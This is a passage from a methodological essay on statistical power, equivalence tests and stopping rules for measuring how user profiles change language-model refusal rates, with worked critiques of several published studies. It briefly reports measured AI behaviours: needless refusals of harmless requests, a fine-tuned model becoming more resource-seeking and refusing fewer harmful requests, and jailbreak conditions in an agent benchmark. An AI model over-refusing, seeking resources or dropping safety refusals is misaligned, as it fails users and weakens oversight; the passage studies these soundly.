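In Kotawala's example, the rates are 65% and 60% and the correlation is 0.30. The paired formula requires 1,028 prompts, but multiplying the one-condition sample size of 736 by 0.7 (one minus the correlation) gives 515. A study with 515 prompts would have about 51% power instead of 80%. Kotawala proves that this error approaches a factor of exactly two as the difference between the rates shrinks, but does not claim that published studies have made it.

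Kotawala says that three common tools can lead to this mistake, namely the formula in Cohen's 1988 textbook, the program G*Power and the two-sample function in the R package pwr. The documentation for pwr contradicts the claim about that package. These tools measure the difference between two rates by Cohen's h, which is 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂. An h of 0.2 is the difference between 50% and 60%, or between 5% and about 10%. Ford, in *Getting started with the pwr package*, finds that the two-sample function requires about 393 people per group for an h of 0.2. That is 2 × 7.85/0.2², so the function counts both variances. The package's one-sample function, which compares one group with a known rate, counts only one. Researchers can test any calculator by entering an h of 0.2, 80% power and a 5% level. If it returns 393, multiplying by 1 − ρ is safe, but if it returns 197, the result also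 needs doubling.

In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) compared two language models with and without an added safety layer. Psychologists judged whether the models responded properly to signs of self-harm or violence. The researchers planned for McNemar's test with an h of 0.2, 80% power and a 5% significance level, and calculated that they needed at least 197 conversations containing risk per model. But a power calculation for McNemar's test also requires a correlation or a share of discordant pairs, and they report neither.

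Dividing 7.85 by 0.2² gives 196.2, which rounds up to 197. Paired data require about 2(1 − ρ) times this number, where ρ is the correlation within pairs, so 197 is correct only if ρ is about 0.5. The required number would be 393 with no correlation, 295 with a correlation of 0.25 and 99 with one of 0.75. Areias and colleagues either assumed a correlation of 0.5 without saying so or used a one-sample formula. They call their calculation conservative because it collapses four possible ratings into two, but it is not conservative if the correlation is below 0.5.

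It is also unclear whether the target of 197 counts pairs or single conversations. The study ended with 499 conversations containing risk, spread over two models and two conditions. If the split was even, there were about 125 pairs per model, which meets the target only if it counts single conversations. None of this threatens the main result, because the safety layer raised the estimated probability of a proper response by 26 points for one model and 59 for the other. But a refusal study that used the same target could miss a difference of a few points, because with 197 pairs, 10% of them discordant, the minimum detectable difference is 6.2 points.

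### Large clusters in a public ranking

Kotawala also applied the formula to published rankings of models, calling a gap resolved if the benchmark has at least as many questions as the formula requires for a gap of that size. This is stricter than statistical significance, because the gap must reach 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96. In 40 comparisons on four benchmarks, all gaps above five points were resolved, as were some between two and five points, but none of two points or less.

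The effect of clustering was most visible on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. When Kotawala treated questions as independent, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved, although one of the four had a p-value of 0.007. Accounting for clustering by subject raised the number to six. Detecting the 6.6-point gap between the fourth and fifth models would require 433 questions if they were independent. The intraclass correlation of the differences was 0.036, but subjects averaged about 859 questions, so the design effect was 31.5 and the required number rose to 13,621.

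A refusal study with a few large hazard categories could have the same problem. With 500 prompts per category, an intraclass correlation of only 0.01 gives a design effect of 6. As with any cluster, this matters only if the claim extends to other categories. Kotawala presents the clustered results as a sensitivity analysis, and the results depend on how the questions are grouped. Splitting each subject in two left five gaps unresolved, while grouping questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved. The difficulty groups are weak evidence because Kotawala formed them from the same models' scores and nobody would sample new questions that way.

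### How many responses per prompt?

A fixed budget can pay for many prompts with one response each or for fewer prompts with several. Let c₁ be the cost of a new prompt and c₂ the cost of a pair of responses, one from each condition, including the work of labelling them. Write s² for σ₁² + σ₂², the response variance in the two conditions together. With n prompts and K responses per condition, the variance of the estimated difference is (ω² + s²/K)/n and the cost is n(c₁ + Kc₂). In the product of the two, n cancels:

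variance × cost = ω²c₁ + s²c₂ + Kω²c₂ + s²c₁/K

The best K makes this product as small as possible. Only the last two terms depend on K. The third term grows with K and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

K = √( (s²/ω²) × (c₁/c₂) )

In the earlier illustration, s² was 0.10 and ω² was 0.038. If a new prompt costs $1 and a pair of responses costs $0.10, the best K is √(2.63 × 10), or about 5. A budget of $1,000 then buys the following:

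| Responses per prompt and condition | Prompts | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 909 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 833 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 667 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 333 | 3.2 |

Any K from about 3 to 10 does nearly as well as the best K, so the team needs only a rough estimate of the costs and variances.

One response per prompt is best when (s²/ω²) × (c₁/c₂) is below 2. In this illustration, that means a new prompt costs less than about three-quarters as much as a pair of responses. This is likely when the team samples prompts from a large existing data set, or when responses are expensive. In *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Pilditch (2026) notes that a single task in some benchmarks for AI agents uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. More responses per prompt help when experts have to write each prompt, or when the profile has a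 similar effect on all prompts, so that ω² is small. If the claim covers only a fixed list of prompts, ω² drops out and extra responses are the only way to gain precision.

### Requests or paraphrases?

Rewording an existing request is usually cheaper than writing a new one, but it adds less information. Suppose that the 0.038 consists of 0.028 for differences between requests and 0.010 for differences between wordings of one request. Every design in the next table uses 800 pairs of responses:

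| Requests | Wordings of each | Responses per wording and condition | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 4 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 1 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 8 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 8 | 6.3 |

A response is most useful when it answers a new request. A new wording of an existing request is more useful than another response to the same wording, because it averages out the peculiarities of the wording as well as the randomness of the response. If paraphrases take almost no effort to produce, a team that can't get more requests should send more wordings once each rather than one wording repeatedly. It still needs some repeated responses if it wants to separate differences between wordings from response noise.

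When wordings do cost something, the same method gives the best number per request:

wordings per request = √( (0.010/0.028) × (cost of a request / cost of a wording) )

If a request costs 20 times as much as a wording, the answer is between two and three.

### How many profiles?

For a claim about profiles in general, the spread between profiles limits the power no matter how many prompts the team uses. With the same spread of 4 points as before, detecting an average effect of 3 points takes at least 7.85 × 4²/3², or about 14 profiles, and 16 after allowing for the t distribution.

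Teams often send every prompt with every profile. An alternative is to send each prompt once without a profile and once with a single profile chosen at random. The variance of the average effect is then τ²/J + σ²/n, where τ is the spread between profiles, J the number of profiles and σ² the 0.138 from before. The next table compares the two designs for an average effect of 3 points, with the total number of responses in brackets:

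| Profiles | Every prompt with every profile | Every prompt with one profile |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,090 prompts (64,900) | 5,960 prompts (11,900) |
| 30 | 1,310 prompts (40,600) | 2,570 prompts (5,140) |
| 100 | 710 prompts (72,000) | 1,430 prompts (2,860) |

Using one profile per prompt needs about twice as many prompts but far fewer responses, so it is much more efficient unless prompts are scarce. However, it gives little information about any individual profile, because with 100 profiles, each would be paired with only 14 prompts. Getting a separate result for every profile requires sending enough prompts with each one.

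In that case, if J profiles share the no-profile condition, it is most efficient to collect about √J times as many responses without a profile as with each profile. For 30 profiles, that is five or six no-profile responses per prompt. Using five would cut the 40,600 responses in the table to about 19,800.

### When refusals are rare

A difference of a given size is easier to detect when refusals are rare, because a rare event has less variance. Ford calculates that an unpaired comparison of 10% with 5% needs 424 people per group, while comparing 55% with 50% needs 1,565. At 90% power, UVA StatLab gives 582 per group for 10% and 5%, and 1,674 for 30% and 25%.

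But a profile may also have a smaller effect, in percentage points, on requests that the model rarely refuses. For the log-odds shift of 0.2 in the earlier table, an unpaired study would need about 1,800 prompts per condition to detect the 4.4-point rise from 30%, and about 36,000 to detect the 0.2-point rise from 1%. A low refusal rate therefore does not necessarily make a profile's effect on everyday questions easier to detect.

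Rare refusals also produce few discordant pairs, and an exact McNemar's test cannot be significant at the 5% level with fewer than six. Even if every discordant pair goes in the same direction, an 80% chance of getting at least six requires an expected count of about eight. If a profile raises the refusal rate from zero to 0.1%, reaching that count takes about 7,900 prompts.

### Choosing borderline prompts

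A team can gain power by choosing prompts that the model refuses about half the time. If a profile again shifts the log-odds by 0.2 on every prompt, it adds 5 points to the refusal rate of prompts refused 50% of the time and 1 point to that of prompts refused 5% of the time. With one response per prompt in each condition, detecting the effect takes about 1,570 prompts at the 50% rate and 7,560 at the 5% rate.

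The result then applies only to borderline prompts. If a tenth of user requests are borderline and the profile has no effect on the rest, a 5-point rise on borderline prompts is a half-point rise overall. Researchers who report the 5-point rise should explain how they chose their prompts.

The team can get some of the extra power and still estimate the overall effect by sampling more borderline prompts than their share of the population, then weighting the results back to that share. The most efficient design samples each group in proportion to its share multiplied by the standard deviation of its difference scores. Suppose borderline prompts are 20% of the population and their difference scores have a variance of 0.49, while those of the rest have a variance of 0.05. The overall variance is 0.138, as in the invented study. Drawing 44% of the sample from the borderline group reduces the number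 of prompts needed to detect a four-point effect from about 680 to about 500.

The team has to identify borderline prompts using different responses from the ones it will analyse. For example, a model might refuse each prompt 20% of the time, with or without a profile. If the team keeps only the prompts that the model answered without a profile, and reuses those answers as the no-profile condition, adding a profile appears to raise the refusal rate from 0% to 20%.

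### Simulating a study before running it

These formulas do not cover every design. A study might cross wordings with profiles, have clusters of very different sizes, or use a permutation test with a correction for 15 profiles. Its power is easiest to find by simulation:

1. Run a pilot with several requests, wordings and profiles, and several responses to each combination.
2. Fit a multilevel model to the pilot data to estimate how much refusals and profile effects vary at each level.
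3. Set the average effect to the smallest difference that matters. In a logistic model, this means adjusting β₁ until the average predicted refusal rate rises by, say, three percentage points.
4. Generate an artificial data set for the planned design, drawing new requests, new profiles and new responses from the model.
5. Analyse it exactly as the real study will be analysed, including any correction for multiple tests.
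6. Repeat the last two steps 1,000 times and count the significant results. Their share is the power.

With 1,000 repetitions and power near 80%, the power estimate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The team can then change the number of requests or profiles and rerun the simulation until the power is high enough.

The power simulation should also include runs with an average effect of zero that keep the variation in effects between requests and profiles. About 5% of these data sets should give a significant result. If 15% do, the planned test is unsuitable, for example because it ignores the variation between profiles, and its calculated power would be misleading.

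The simulation depends on the pilot, and five profiles give a poor estimate of the spread between profiles, so the team should repeat the simulation with a larger spread and check that the design still works. Miller recommends that a pilot drawn from a larger set of questions include whole clusters, because isolated questions give little information about how alike the questions in a cluster are. Chandrahas's software library evalci can simulate a simple comparison of two models, with a setting for how often the same items are easy or hard for both. Chandrahas describes that setting as only indicative, and it does not replace a statistical model fitted to pilot data.

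### Why not add prompts until the result is significant?

Responses are easy to generate, so a team with a p-value of 0.08 may add another 400 prompts and test again. Each further test raises the chance of a false positive. If the profile has no effect, that chance is 5% with one test. The tests share data, so the risks do not simply add up, but for tests after equal batches of prompts, the chance of at least one false positive is 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. It approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

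The simplest remedy is to fix the number of prompts in advance and test once. A team that wants to be able to stop early can use a group sequential design, which medical trials have used for decades. It fixes the number of tests in advance and makes each one stricter. With five equally spaced tests, Pocock's rule requires a p-value below 0.016 at each. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts with a very strict cutoff and relaxes it to 2.04 standard errors at the last test, close to the usual 1.96. It raises the maximum number of prompts by only about 3% over a single test, compared with 23% for Pocock's rule, but gives less chance of stopping very early.

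Another method allows a test after every prompt, with no limit. Kotawala applies it to paired data by treating the discordant pairs as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether the next discordant pair will be a refusal only with the profile or only without it. If the profile has no effect, the bets are fair, and no strategy can give the gambler more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The team can therefore stop and declare a difference whenever the gambler's wealth reaches $20. If the gambler spreads the stake evenly over all possible splits between the two directions, the wealth after b and c discordant pairs is

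wealth = 2^(b + c) × b! c! / (b + c + 1)!

For the 20 and 36 discordant pairs in the invented study, this is only $1.60, although McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.03. With 56 discordant pairs, the split would have to be at least 40 to 16 to reach the threshold. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires more data. In Kotawala's simulations of two real comparisons, false positive rates stayed below 5%, but the method needed on average 1.84 and 2.32 times as many questions as a fixed design. It is better suited to rankings that are continually extended than to a refusal study with a definite end. The bets also assume independent prompts, so a team with several wordings per request would need a different version.

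A stopping rule can also be based on precision instead of significance. Pilditch's software, optstop, stops collecting responses when the credible interval for a model's score is narrow enough, by default when a 97% interval is less than 5 points wide. This does not favour significant results in the way that waiting for a small p-value does, because the width of the interval depends little on which condition is ahead. In nine test settings with about 200 items and ten responses to each, optstop would have cut the number of responses by 57% to 97%, and by 59% to 84% where answers were scored right or wrong, the case closest to refusals. Scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.6 points.

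Refusal researchers would need to apply the stopping rule to the paired difference and ask for a narrower interval, because the default precision of 2.5 points either way is for a single score and is too coarse for finding a difference of two or three points. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals with a nominal level of 94% contained the true value only about 80% of the time. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the software delays stopping by treating the interval as five times as wide as it is, because a short run can easily miss rare successes at a dangerous task. This safeguard would be just as useful for rare refusals of harmless questions. A team that stops as soon as a Bayesian interval excludes zero can still produce too many false positives, because it is again waiting for a favourable result.

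## What does a finding of no difference show?

A team that fixes its number of prompts in advance may still get no significant result. Suppose it tests another profile on the 400 prompts, and the model refuses 21 of them only with this profile and 19 only without it. The difference is 0.5 points, with a standard error of 1.6 points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.75. But the 95% interval runs from −2.6 to 3.6 points, so the profile's effect could be anything from removing 26 refusals per thousand requests to adding 36.

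A non-significant result like this one is therefore not evidence that the profile has no effect, but researchers often treat it as if it were. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

### Power calculated from the observed difference

Some researchers interpret a non-significant result by calculating the study's power afterwards, assuming that the true difference equals the observed one. If this "observed power" is high, they conclude that the study would have found a real effect. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, list 19 journals that had published articles in favour of such calculations and show that the reasoning fails.

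Observed power depends only on the p-value. If a result lies z standard errors from zero, observed power is the probability that a new result, drawn from a bell curve centred on z, falls more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A p-value of 0.05 therefore always gives an observed power of 50%, a p-value of 0.22 gives 23%, and a p-value of 0.75 gives 6%. A non-significant z-test can never have high observed power. The 23% power of the unpaired comparison in the invented study was observed power, so it gave no information beyond the p-value of 0.22.

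Observed power can also make weaker evidence for no effect look stronger. A study with a p-value of 0.08 has an observed power of 42%, compared with 6% for one with a p-value of 0.75. Judged by observed power, the first study would be the better evidence for no effect, even though its result is further from zero.

Hoenig and Heisey extend the criticism to power calculated for a difference that the researchers consider important. In their example, the estimate is 2, the standard error is just over 1, and the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The interval includes 4, so the data do not rule out a true effect of that size, even though the test had 97% power to detect it and found no significant difference.

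Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) replies that power calculated after a study is not automatically invalid. That is right for judging a design, because a reader can reasonably ask whether a published study had enough prompts to detect a three-point difference. But to learn which differences remain plausible given the results, the reader needs the confidence interval.

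### Two one-sided tests

A study can show that an effect is small, but not that it is exactly zero. Before seeing the data, researchers choose an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference they would still count as negligible. In an equivalence test, they assume that the effect is at least as large as the margin and look for evidence against that, whereas in an ordinary test they start by assuming no effect.

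Let Δ be the margin, d the observed difference and SE its standard error. The usual procedure, which Hoenig and Heisey credit to Schuirmann (1987), consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level:

- The true difference is above −Δ if (d + Δ)/SE is greater than 1.645.
- The true difference is below Δ if (d − Δ)/SE is less than −1.645.

The team can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed, which happens exactly when the 90% interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side. The chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true difference cannot be both too high and too low.

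In the example, the 90% interval is 0.5 ± 2.6, or −2.1 to 3.1 points. It lies within a 5-point margin but extends slightly beyond a 3-point one, where the p-value for the upper test is 0.06. The team can report that the profile changes the refusal rate by less than five points, but not that the change is less than three.

As Lakens points out, an equivalence test and an ordinary test together have four possible outcomes. With a 5-point margin, they look like this:

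| Difference and standard error (points) | 90% interval | Significant? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.6 | −2.1 to 3.1 | No | Yes |
| 4 and 1.86 (the invented study, paired) | 0.9 to 7.1 | Yes | No |
| 2 and 0.9 | 0.5 to 3.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 and 3.3 (the invented study, unpaired) | −1.4 to 9.4 | No | No |

The third outcome is common in large studies. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran about 60,000 tests of six models, both directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work on a task. Two of the three scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both changes were statistically significant, but also equivalent to no change within the ±2-point margin Gringras had registered in advance.

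### How many prompts does equivalence take?

If the true difference is zero, 80% of observed differences fall within 1.28 standard errors of it. For 80% power, the margin therefore has to equal 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors. With N prompts and difference scores of variance σ², this gives

N = 8.56 × σ² / Δ²

With 10% of pairs discordant, a 3-point margin requires about 950 prompts, slightly more than the 864 needed to detect a 3-point difference. A 1-point margin requires about 8,560. A study with 400 prompts would pass the 3-point test 20% of the time, even if the profile had no effect. If the true difference is one point, the requirement for a 3-point margin rises to about 1,540 prompts.

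*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 6.18 in place of 8.56, which would give about 690 prompts. With 6.18, each one-sided test fails 20% of the time. Either failure prevents a claim of equivalence, so the actual power is 60%, and the paper's sample sizes need to be about 1.4 times as large.

### Showing that refusals of harmful requests have not fallen

When requests are dangerous, a developer may not mind if a profile raises refusals, as long as it doesn't lower them much. The team then needs only the first of the two tests. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test, and use it to show that a cheaper or more convenient treatment is not much worse than the standard one. A profile passes if the lower end of its 90% interval is above −Δ. With a 3-point margin, the profile in the example fails the two-sided test but passes this one, because its lower end is −2.1.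 The multiplier for this one-sided test is 6.18, so about 690 prompts are enough.

Hoenig and Heisey mention product safety as an area where many people want to reverse the burden of proof in this way. A developer that runs a tiny study will probably find no significant fall in refusals with an ordinary test and may declare the profile safe, but the same study will usually fail a non-inferiority test.

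If a model refuses nearly all harmful requests, there may be no discordant pairs. The usual standard error is then zero, and the result passes any margin, even with ten prompts. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard alternative by Nam. It calculates the standard error as if the refusal rate had fallen by exactly the margin Δ, and becomes McNemar's test when the margin is zero. If none of n prompts changes, Nam's statistic is √(nΔ/(1 − Δ)), so passing a 2-percentage-point margin takes at least 133 prompts.

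### Choosing a margin

A wide enough margin makes any result look equivalent, so researchers have to set the margin before they see the data. Many never state one. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed language model (one made smaller or cheaper to run) performs as well as the original, and found no margin declared in advance for any of them. *PRISM* (2026) used a margin of 7 points that a reviewer suggested after the results were known. All five comparisons passed, but the paper labels the analysis exploratory and says nobody had established that a 7-point difference was negligible.

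Lakens suggests that researchers who have no practical or theoretical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. This is a poor rule for refusals, because it gives the smallest studies the widest margins. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a practical criterion, such as a service agreement, over a round number.

For refusals, the margin can be based on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones a day, and its developer would tolerate a 3-point rise in refusals of harmless requests, or 30,000 needless refusals. If the developer considers one harmful answer as bad as 5,000 needless refusals, it should tolerate up to six more harmful answers, which gives a margin of 0.6 points. If 2% of harmful prompts are refused in one condition but not the other, it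 takes about 3,400 harmful prompts to show that refusals have not fallen by that much. The developer has to choose the weight of 5,000 by judgement, but stating it lets readers substitute their own.

The margin should also reflect the baseline refusal rate. A rise of two percentage points may be negligible when a model already refuses 30% of requests, but it triples a refusal rate of 1%.

A team can avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest margin its data would pass, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the example, that margin is 3.1 points. Readers can then compare it with the largest change they would accept.

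### Comparing a condition with itself

Before trusting any of these tests, a team can run the no-profile condition twice and compare the two runs. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of such comparisons should be significant. If many more are, the analysis has a fault.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compared each of 40 model configurations with itself on three sets of questions. One set tested whether a model seeks resources for itself, and another whether it accepts human oversight. Each of these had 30 questions, with six paraphrases per question. The third had 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. With a cluster bootstrap by question, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons on resource seeking, one on oversight and none on harmful requests. These results are reassuring but imprecise,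 because two in 40 is compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from 1% to 17%.

The companion paper *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) added a second check, using a method of generating text that in theory leaves the model's responses unchanged. The check exposed two software defects that would have looked like changes in quality. A refusal study could run a similar check by passing the no-profile prompts through the code that inserts profiles, with nothing to insert.

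Self-comparisons cannot detect that a test wrongly ignores clusters. Two runs of the same condition differ only through randomness in the responses, which is independent from one wording to the next, so the test would pass. It would still give too many false positives when a profile affects all the wordings of a request together. Self-comparisons on one server also cannot reveal differences between servers, which reached about three points in Kaplan's study of drift, so teams should run both conditions on the same server.

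### What Kaplan's study could rule out

To check that the method could detect real changes, Kaplan deliberately caused some by fine-tuning two models (training them further) on 6,000 answers to medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. When all the answers were harmful, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, declined to seek resources for itself 12 percentage points less often than when all were correct. It also refused 62% of the harmful requests instead of 79%.

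The smallest shift the study could detect with 80% power was about 3 to 11 points for self-interest, but 11 to 23 points for refusals of harmful requests. In a typical refusal comparison, which used 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 14.7 points. Detecting a three-point shift would take about 840 requests.

Kaplan reported equivalence bounds for self-interest and oversight but none for refusals. Given the standard errors, even an observed difference of zero in refusals would have left a bound of about 7 to 14 points. Kaplan also compared the reported bounds with a reference margin of 5 points, which was not fixed before the measurements.

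One of the equivalence results held only when the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest score after training on 75% harmful answers was within 2.9 points of its score after correct training. With reasoning off, the same trained model scored 30 points lower. Finding no effect of a profile with reasoning on therefore doesn't show that there is none with reasoning off.

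The experiment closest to a profile placed 100 earlier medical exchanges in the model's context instead of training the model on them. Harmful exchanges changed the self-interest score by less than 2.5 points compared with correct ones. But after harmful exchanges, the model left 7% of all the questions unanswered because it ran out of space while reasoning, compared with none after correct exchanges. The 2.5-point bound therefore covers only the questions that the model answered.

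The study is a single-author preprint about fine-tuning, and it tested two small models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Its methods would suit a study of user profiles, but its results do not show how much profiles change refusals.

### Averages that hide opposite changes

Suppose the 400 prompts consist of 300 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and a profile makes the model refuse six more of the harmless requests and six fewer of the harmful ones. The average change would be zero. With 10% of pairs discordant, the 90% interval would be −2.6 to 2.6 points, which passes a 3-point margin even though the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by six points.

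Such cancellation happens in practice. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan found little change in the average over seven kinds of behaviour, even though the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. With one of Gringras's scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher on the same questions.

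A team should therefore set a margin for each category that matters and test each category separately. If it claims equivalence only when every category passes, it doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, but it does need enough prompts in each category.

Opposite changes can also cancel within a category. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them the two models still differed on individual questions. In the most extreme case, 17% of answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

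For refusals, the self-comparison shows how much of this switching is random. If 10% of prompts switch when the team adds a profile and 9% switch between two runs without one, the profile probably has little effect on individual prompts. If 20% switch with the profile, it is probably making the model refuse some prompts more often and others less often, even if the average difference is zero.

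## What could published studies of user profiles and refusal have detected?

A reader can often work out what a published study was able to detect from its refusal rates, p-values and sample sizes. Four studies measured how information about a person changes what a model refuses or answers, and they disagree about the direction of the effect:

- Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave models a short user biography, which tended to increase refusals.
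- *No for Some, Yes for Others* asked models how a particular kind of person would classify a text. Models refused more often for some kinds of people than for others.
- Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, a model that is now obsolete. It refused political requests more often when they clashed with the user's politics.
- Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave models memories of a user's past conversations, which increased harmful answers.

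| Study | What varied | Requests | Outcome | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yildirim | One biography, with or without a mental-health disclosure | 176 tasks | Refusal at any point in the task | 4.5 to 12, depending on the model |
| *No for Some, Yes for Others* | 15 kinds of person | About 12,700 texts | Refusal phrase at the start of the response | 2.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Five biographies per identity | 105 borderline requests | Refusal or evasion, labelled by GPT-4o | 8 |
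| Guo and colleagues | Memories of ten users | 750 harmful queries | Harmful answer | 3 to 5 |

The last column assumes 80% power and a single test at the 5% level. The other assumptions differ by study and appear with each calculation below.

### Adding one sentence to a biography

Yildirim used AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) will complete harmful multi-step tasks. Eight models attempted 176 harmful tasks, their harmless counterparts, and the harmful tasks with a jailbreak (instructions meant to suppress refusals). The models attempted each set with no biography, with a biography of a project coordinator who likes reading and films, and with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Every refusal rate corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 176, which implies one run per task and condition.

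Yildirim compared refusals with McNemar's exact test and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the eight models in each comparison. There were 24 tests of the mental-health sentence, one for each combination of model and task type, and none was significant after correction.

If 10% of tasks were discordant, the minimum detectable difference would be 6.5 points for one model. The published p-values give a better figure, because they reveal how many tasks changed. For example, DeepSeek 3.2 refused 100 harmful tasks with the plain biography and 109 with the added sentence, and the p-value was 0.064. The exact test gives that p-value if 19 tasks changed, 14 in one direction and 5 in the other. The same calculation works for most of the other models:

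| Model | Change in refusals of harmful tasks (points) | p-value | Tasks that changed | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.7 | 0.375 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.7 | 0.375 | 5 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +5.1 | 0.064 | 19 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.1 | 0.093 | 23 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.8 | 0.405 | 23 | 7.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | +6.2 | 0.161 | 51 | 11.1 |
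| GPT 5-mini | −2.8 | 0.597 | 57 | 11.8 |

The eighth model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a net change of one task and a p-value of 1, which many different numbers of discordant pairs could produce. The 4.5-point figure for the other two Claude models comes from the rule that an exact test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach significance, and assumes that every change goes in the same direction.

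Every observed change is smaller than the test could reliably detect. The two GPT models changed their behaviour on about 30% of tasks, and some of those changes were probably random variation between runs. If the sentence had raised these models' refusals by five points, the study would probably not have detected it.

If only one model responds to the sentence, the correction requires a p-value below 0.05/8, which raises the minimum detectable difference from 6.5 points to 8.2. Averaging over all eight models makes smaller changes detectable. On average, the sentence raised refusals of harmful tasks by 1.8 points. If the changes in different models were independent, the standard error of this average would be about 1.0 point and the minimum detectable difference 2.7. The true standard error is probably larger, because all eight models attempted the same tasks.

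These calculations treat the 176 tasks as independent, as Yildirim does. If the tasks are 44 behaviours in four versions each, only the behaviours are independent. Perfect correlation between versions of the same behaviour would raise the minimum detectable difference at 10% discordance from 6.5 to 12.3 points, but tasks would then change in groups of four, and none of the counts in the table is a multiple of four. An intraclass correlation of 0.4 would raise the minimum to 9.5 points.

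The study also used only one biography and one wording of the disclosure. In a smaller experiment on three models, Yildirim replaced the mental-health sentence with one about a chronic health condition or a physical disability. These alternatives did not consistently produce the same effects, which Yildirim takes as a sign that some effects may be specific to mental health.

That inference needs a direct comparison between the disclosures, because one effect can be significant and another not even when the two are nearly the same size. The appendix includes such comparisons, and they give only weak evidence that mental health is special. For the harm score, which measures how fully the agent completed the task, one of the six comparisons between the mental-health sentence and an alternative was significant after correction on harmless tasks, and none was on harmful tasks. For refusals, none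 of the 12 comparisons was significant on either kind of task.

### Comparing kinds of user

Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write five biographies for each identity, such as women, conservatives or people aged 55 to 64. They then sent 45 requests for censored information, 30 left-leaning political requests, and 30 right-leaning ones. The published counts imply ten responses to each request with each biography.

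They tested the differences with analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The paper gives only some of the gaps in refusal rates, but a reader can recover the rest from its sums of squares. The analysis used the number of refusals out of ten for each combination of biography and request. If each identity has g combinations and the sum of squares for identity is S, the gap between two identities is

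gap = √(2S/g) refusals out of ten

For right-leaning requests, the comparison of liberals with conservatives has g = 5 × 30 = 150 and S = 774.4. These values give a gap of 3.2 refusals out of ten, or 32 percentage points, which matches the published refusal rates of 76% for liberal users and 44% for conservative users.

The analysis treated all these combinations as independent, but the independent units for a claim about identity are the ten biographies, five for each identity. If the biographies' refusal rates have a standard deviation of 4 points within each identity, the minimum detectable difference is 8.1 points. The standard deviation isn't published, so the last column of the next table gives the largest standard deviation at which each gap would still be significant in a t-test on ten biographies.

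| Comparison | Requests | Gap (points) | Largest standard deviation for significance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Right-leaning | 32 | 22 |
| Liberal and conservative | Left-leaning | 28 | 19 |
| Asian American and Hispanic | Censored information | 14 | 9.4 |
| Ages 35–44 and 55–64 | Censored information | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Women and men | Right-leaning | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Women and men | Censored information | 3.4 | 2.3 |

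The political gaps would remain statistically significant under almost any plausible variation between biographies, but the gender gaps probably would not. Residual variation in the published analysis would alone produce a standard deviation of two to three points, even if no biography generally tended to provoke refusals. The gender results also have p-values of 0.01 and 0.02 in a table of 12 tests, so neither would pass a Bonferroni correction.

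Li and colleagues checked for this kind of variation by comparing two sets of biographies for Black users and two sets for White users. Refusal rates on requests for censored information differed significantly between sets that described the same identity. Some of the differences between ethnic groups, ages and genders on those requests could therefore come from the particular biographies. GPT-3.5 also wrote all five biographies of a set in one response, so they are not fully independent, and the effective sample size for each set may be smaller than five.

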